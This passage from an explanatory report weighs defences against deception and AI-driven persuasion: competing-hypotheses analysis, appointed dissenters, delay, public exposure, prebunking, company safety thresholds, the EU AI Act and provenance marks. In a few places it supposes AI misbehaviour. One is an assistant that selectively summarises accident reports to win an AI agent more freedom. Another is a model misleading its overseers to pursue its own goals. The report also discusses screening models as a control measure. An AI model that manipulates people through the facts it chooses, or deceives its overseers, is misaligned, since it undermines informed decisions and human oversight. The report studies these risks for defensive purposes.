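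Stech and Elsässer worry about the opposite error, that the method can make analysts easier to deceive. It does not require analysts to estimate how often the evidence would appear if the explanation were false. In their hypothetical example, an agency detects krypton gas, which they treat as a by-product of uranium enrichment, and infers a nuclear weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines. Suppose the agency thought there was a 10% chance of a programme, and that a programme would give off detectable krypton 90% of the time. If pipelines produce the same finding 30% of the time, the chance of a programme rises only to 25%. If they produce it 1% of the time, the chance rises to 91%. A government that wanted to frighten its neighbours could release krypton on purpose to suggest that it had a programme.

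Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Twenty-five of them received half a day's training in it. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a man belonged to, from the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The right answer had a 46% probability. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer.

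The training made analysts more likely to consider which facts helped to distinguish the tribes (20 trained analysts against 8 untrained) and to check how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions (15 against 1). But only three trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 untrained ones. Nine of the trained analysts reached a final conclusion that contradicted their own table, and just five followed the rule to count only inconsistencies.

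The trial had so few participants that it could have missed a benefit or harm of about 25 percentage points. It also didn't test whether analysts could detect deception, because the researchers told them that the man had taken a truth serum. Earlier tests were even smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 participants, in which the method reduced bias only among people with no experience of analysis.

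A language model could fill in a table of ten explanations and 500 reports within minutes. An adversary could respond by planting more reports. If, say, fifty planted articles contradicted the true explanation, they would count as fifty inconsistencies unless the analyst first grouped them by origin. If the model that fills in the table has already treated a forgery as genuine, the table will repeat that mistake and make the analysis look more thorough than it is.

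### Appointed dissenters

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. In the three weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the unit's head warned four times that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government, who did not change their minds.

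The record of who else warned is disputed. IDA, an American defence research institute, writes that junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm several times and were ignored. According to Ynetnews, the Israeli army's own inquiry found that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. CTC Sentinel (2024) says that early assessments of this kind turned out to be wrong. The accounts may partly concern different things, because a warning that Hamas might attack soon is not a sign that it will attack the next morning. Still, the inquiry's finding is hard to reconcile with the sentries' reports. People can also easily collect the warnings that came true and forget those from quieter years.

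An appointed dissenter's disagreement carries little information, because everyone knows that disagreeing is his job. Suppose he warns of war in 90% of the months before a war and in 60% of all other months. His warning then multiplies the odds of war by only 1.5, so a minister who had put the chance at 2% should raise it to about 3%. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found in experiments that people who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking in a group than people who played the role of dissenter.

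Heuer wanted a small counterdeception staff to do work too large for one analyst, such as building the best possible case that the Soviet Union was misleading America about its missiles. He didn't want the staff to become an elite or an official devil's advocate, but he offered no test of whether it could avoid this.

A red team goes further than a dissenter by playing the enemy. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, note that a good one needs experienced people, long preparation and constant attention from instructors. They propose using AI to generate opponents that adapt, which could allow staffs that have never had a red team to use one. But an AI opponent built on the same model as the staff's own assistant may miss the same things. And because a model can write a fluent case against anything, the staff may soon give its objections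 as little weight as the appointed dissenter's.

### Who gains, and can it wait?

A decision-maker can also use the deception planner's chain to check her own decision. She asks what she is about to do, who would benefit, and whether they could have supplied any of the evidence. If she is about to move the reserve away from the ford, the obvious beneficiary is an enemy who wants to cross there, and the radio traffic that prompted the move came from him.

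Asking who benefits from a decision takes a few minutes, but nobody seems to have tested it as a defence. It can mislead, because honest allies benefit from many good decisions and enemies benefit from many things they didn't cause, so it is better for choosing what to check than for deciding what is true. It has an advantage against AI because it doesn't depend on finding a false statement. An assistant that reduced the accident reports to one line would not have lied to the minister, but the minister could still notice that the recommendation gave AI agents more freedom, and ask someone else for the full reports.

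Waiting is more burdensome, but better evidence supports it. If reports that would expose a deception arrive at random, one a day on average, there is a 63% chance that at least one will arrive within a day and a 95% chance within three days. AI's effects on opinion also fade with time, and an AI lost its lead over trained debaters once researchers made its replies shorter and slower. Limits on length and speed are among the few restrictions on persuasive AI that have worked in an experiment, though the participants were members of the public with little at stake.

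In October 1973 Israel could not have waited three days. A rule of delay should therefore apply only to irreversible steps and still allow reversible precautions, such as moving a reserve halfway. Even these precautions are risky if the other side sees them as preparations to attack. The deceiver can also use the extra time, and an AI agent could fill it with fresh evidence with almost no effort.

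### The price of suspicion

Every method so far relies on people doubting more, which also leads them to reject true information. Suppose an intelligence service receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are deceptive. With ordinary caution, its analysts reject 80% of the deceptive reports and 10% of the honest ones, so they stop 16 deceptions and discard 98 honest reports. If a new director tells them to suspect everything, they might reject 95% of the deceptive reports and 30% of the honest ones. They would then stop 19 deceptions and discard 294 honest reports, losing 196 more honest reports to stop three more deceptions.

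Heuer argues that analysts who distrust all their evidence fall back on what they already believed and dismiss whatever doesn't fit. If the enemy has built his deception on their preconceptions, the reports they dismiss will mostly be true. He adds that a magician's audience is already alert, and that the magician uses this alertness to direct their attention.

The CIA's treatment of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1964, shows the harm that suspicion can do. Some CIA officers thought he was a plant and could explain every fact in his favour as part of the plot. The agency confined him for more than three years before it accepted that he was genuine. In November 1977, four years after wrongly explaining away Egypt's preparations for war, Israeli military intelligence judged that Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a trick to cover an attack, but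 the offer led to peace.

Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 attack on Israel. In each, the victim had specific signs of an attack but discounted them because they conflicted with its general assumptions. He concluded that such signs should get more weight. Heuer replied that Ben-Zvi had left out the cases in which a government saw alarming signs and was right to ignore them. Collecting more information doesn't solve this problem, because in experiments it made people more confident without making them more accurate.

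The same trade-off applies to provocations. *Smoke and mirrors* (2025), a brief from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), describes Russian flights into NATO airspace as a trap in which reacting too little or too much invites further recklessness.

AI changes the proportion of reports that are deceptive. If 500 of the 1,000 were deceptive, ordinary caution would let 100 of them through, and nearly one in five accepted reports would be false. General suspicion would cut that to about one in 15, so it would be more reasonable than before, but the service would also reject 150 of the 500 true reports. A large number of AI-written forgeries could therefore harm a service that believed none of them, by making it reject true reports.

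### Exposing campaigns in public

In 1981 the US government set up the Active Measures Working Group to answer Soviet disinformation. Officials from the State Department, the CIA, the FBI and other agencies met part-time, collected planted stories and forgeries that embassies around the world sent in, and published what they could prove. Their best-known case was a story that the American army had created the AIDS virus. An Indian newspaper first printed the story in 1983, and Soviet media spread it widely from 1985.

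The group described the campaign in a 1987 report. Mikhail Gorbachev complained about the report to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that October, and Soviet officials soon began to disown the story. This is unusually direct evidence that an exposure reached the people responsible, but it doesn't prove that exposure alone stopped them. Gorbachev also wanted better relations with Washington, and American officials had warned that cooperation on AIDS research would suffer if the story continued.

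The exposure had less effect on people who had already heard the story. In a survey of 500 African Americans published in 2005, about a quarter said that a government laboratory had produced AIDS. Soviet propaganda doesn't fully explain that belief, because American health officials had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain tried exposing Russian plans. In December 2021 American officials told reporters that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government. In February American officials said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack with actors and corpses.

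No such film appeared. The disclosures may have made it useless, or Russia may have dropped the idea for another reason. Separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine announced an emergency evacuation on 18 February, but data in the video files showed that they had recorded the announcements two days earlier. Western governments agreed on heavy sanctions within days of the invasion. The warnings probably helped them prepare, though an invasion on that scale might have united them anyway.

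The disclosures did not prevent the war or persuade everyone who needed persuading. President Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic, French military intelligence thought Russia would lose too much by invading, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. Publishing intelligence also risks exposing its source. And if a warning does make an enemy call off an attack, it will look like a false alarm, which makes the next warning easier to ignore.

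Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, a permanent body that opened in January 2022, identifies foreign influence campaigns and trains officials and journalists to deal with them. One of its early problems was a campaign claiming that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Swedish authorities publicly rebutted the claim, but it continued to circulate abroad. The agency can count its warnings and courses, but it cannot compare the results with what would have happened without them.

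AI mostly makes exposure harder by increasing the amount of material to expose. A working group of part-time officials could debunk one story about AIDS, but not 1,500 headlines written for rural Bangladesh. Convincing fakes also give a guilty government an excuse to dismiss genuine photographs. But AI companies can publish what they see of campaigns run on their own models, a source of evidence the working group lacked.

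### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a manipulative technique before they meet it, usually with a weakened example. It has better experimental evidence than any other defence for the public. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language, and tested them on almost 30,000 people. More than 22,000 of them took part in a YouTube test, where the videos ran as advertisements. Within a day of watching, viewers were about five percentage points more likely than other users to recognise a technique. Each view cost as little as five US cents.

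A later trial on Instagram found a gap of 21 points that was still there after five months. The researchers showed a 19-second video to 375,597 British users, but the result comes from about 800 people who answered a quiz. People who answer quizzes in advertisements may remember videos unusually well.

The effects usually fade sooner. In five experiments with more than 11,000 people, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that texts and videos could still help after a month, while the benefit of a game faded faster. A reminder restored some of the lost benefit. A government would therefore have to repeat its warnings, perhaps monthly before an election.

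Prebunking can also make people distrust true information. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed trials of games that teach people to spot fake news, and found that players mostly became more inclined to call any headline false. They were hardly better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Researchers have mainly measured whether people recognise persuasive tricks, which is at least two steps away from a decision. Recognising tricks may also be the wrong skill against AI, because persuasive chatbots seem to rely more on making many factual claims. Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them doesn't seem to be enough either, since voters who knew this still shifted their views.

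### Limits on the AI systems themselves

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a danger to test for before it releases a model. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels, the thresholds above which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still labels this threshold exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm can reasonably be expected as a result. The company would then have to add safeguards and make a written case that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing the model to outsiders.

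The definition includes behaviour as well as beliefs, which improves on most research. But it gives no figure for "substantially", and the company's published experiments involved stakes of only a few pounds. Google DeepMind (2026) says it measures both how often a model manipulates people and how effective the manipulation is. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework depends on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability. The company may also count a release as less risky if a rival's equally capable model is already available with weak safeguards.

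The threshold covers people who misuse a model. A separate threshold, for stealth and situational awareness, would cover a model that misled its overseers to pursue its own goals. For manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, partly because the harm would be slow and society could defend itself. That argument relies on defences like the ones above.

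In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. Under the revised framework, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These measures can stop a known abuser, as OpenAI's 2026 reports on Chinese and Russian operations show. They are less suited to discovering before release that a new model is much more persuasive than the last. The slow pace of the harm counted against tracking persuasion at OpenAI and was a reason for lighter security at Google DeepMind.

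Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

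To enforce Article 5 of the EU AI Act, a prosecutor would have to prove the technique, the distorted decision and the harm. Historians struggle to prove these in Rommel's case, even with access to the archives. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to pay a European fine. Above all, the Act targets techniques rather than persuasiveness. In Google DeepMind's experiments on public policy, a model told not to deceive changed about as many minds as one told to manipulate, so a company could obey Article 5 and still sell a very persuasive system.

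Provenance marking records where content came from. Some systems attach a signed history to a photograph. Others hide a signal in the content. In text, they do this by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that a detector can find. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that it can be detected, with extra time for systems already on the market.

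Marking content to show its origin works when everyone cooperates. But a screenshot can remove a photograph's signed history, thorough rewriting weakens a mark in text, and an operator with his own model can leave the mark out. A mark also identifies text as machine-written without showing whether it is false. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed AI-written policy arguments to 1,601 Americans and found that labelling them as AI-generated did not significantly change their persuasiveness. Marking has more promise for authenticating a defender's own material, since an army whose cameras sign every picture can at least tell which pictures are its own.

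Some AI safety researchers propose putting a second, weaker model between a powerful AI and its user. It would rephrase every answer to remove charm, pressure and wording tailored to the user, and it could rephrase the user's questions so that the powerful model learned less about them. Related proposals would limit the length of conversations, or allow only a few screened employees with no other access to the company's systems to talk to a new model. Nobody has yet shown that any of these defences works against a very persuasive system. Rephrasing would also leave the choice of facts unchanged, and that choice may be what persuades people most. A stricter second model that cut each answer to five claims and searched for omitted facts might do more.

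### Which defences would last?

Prebunking is supported by the best trials, but it teaches people to recognise tricks that a persuasive AI may not need. The defences most likely to last don't require anyone to recognise a lie. The table lists the defences from most to least durable, though the order is a judgment.

| Defence | Evidence that it works | Likely durability against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before irreversible acts, and slowing AI advice | Moderate: experiments on the public, none on officials | High: it also weakens misleading arguments made of true facts |
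| Channels an adversary can't write to | Moderate: good wartime cases, no trials | High for physical evidence, low for text |
| Asking who gains | None beyond the reasoning | High, but only as a guide to what to check |
| Public exposure | Moderate: a few strong cases with other possible causes | Medium: investigators can't keep up with every campaign |
| Dissenters and red teams | Mixed: Israel's warned, and leaders ignored it | Medium: cheaper with AI, but copies of one model share errors |
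| Searching for incongruities | Weak: mostly anecdotes | Medium for objects, low for text |
| Prebunking | Strong for recognising techniques, weak for decisions | Low to medium: it needs repeating |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Poor: no gain in accuracy in the best trial | Low unless analysts group reports by origin |
| Company thresholds and Article 5 | None yet on results | Low against operators who run their own models |
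| Provenance marking | Good for identifying marked content, poor for reducing persuasion | Low against forgers, higher for a defender's own material |
| A second model that rephrases advice | None | Unknown |

A government is least able to wait in a crisis, when a deceiver has most to gain. To decide quickly, it has to build its independent channels beforehand and practise using them while the stakes are low.
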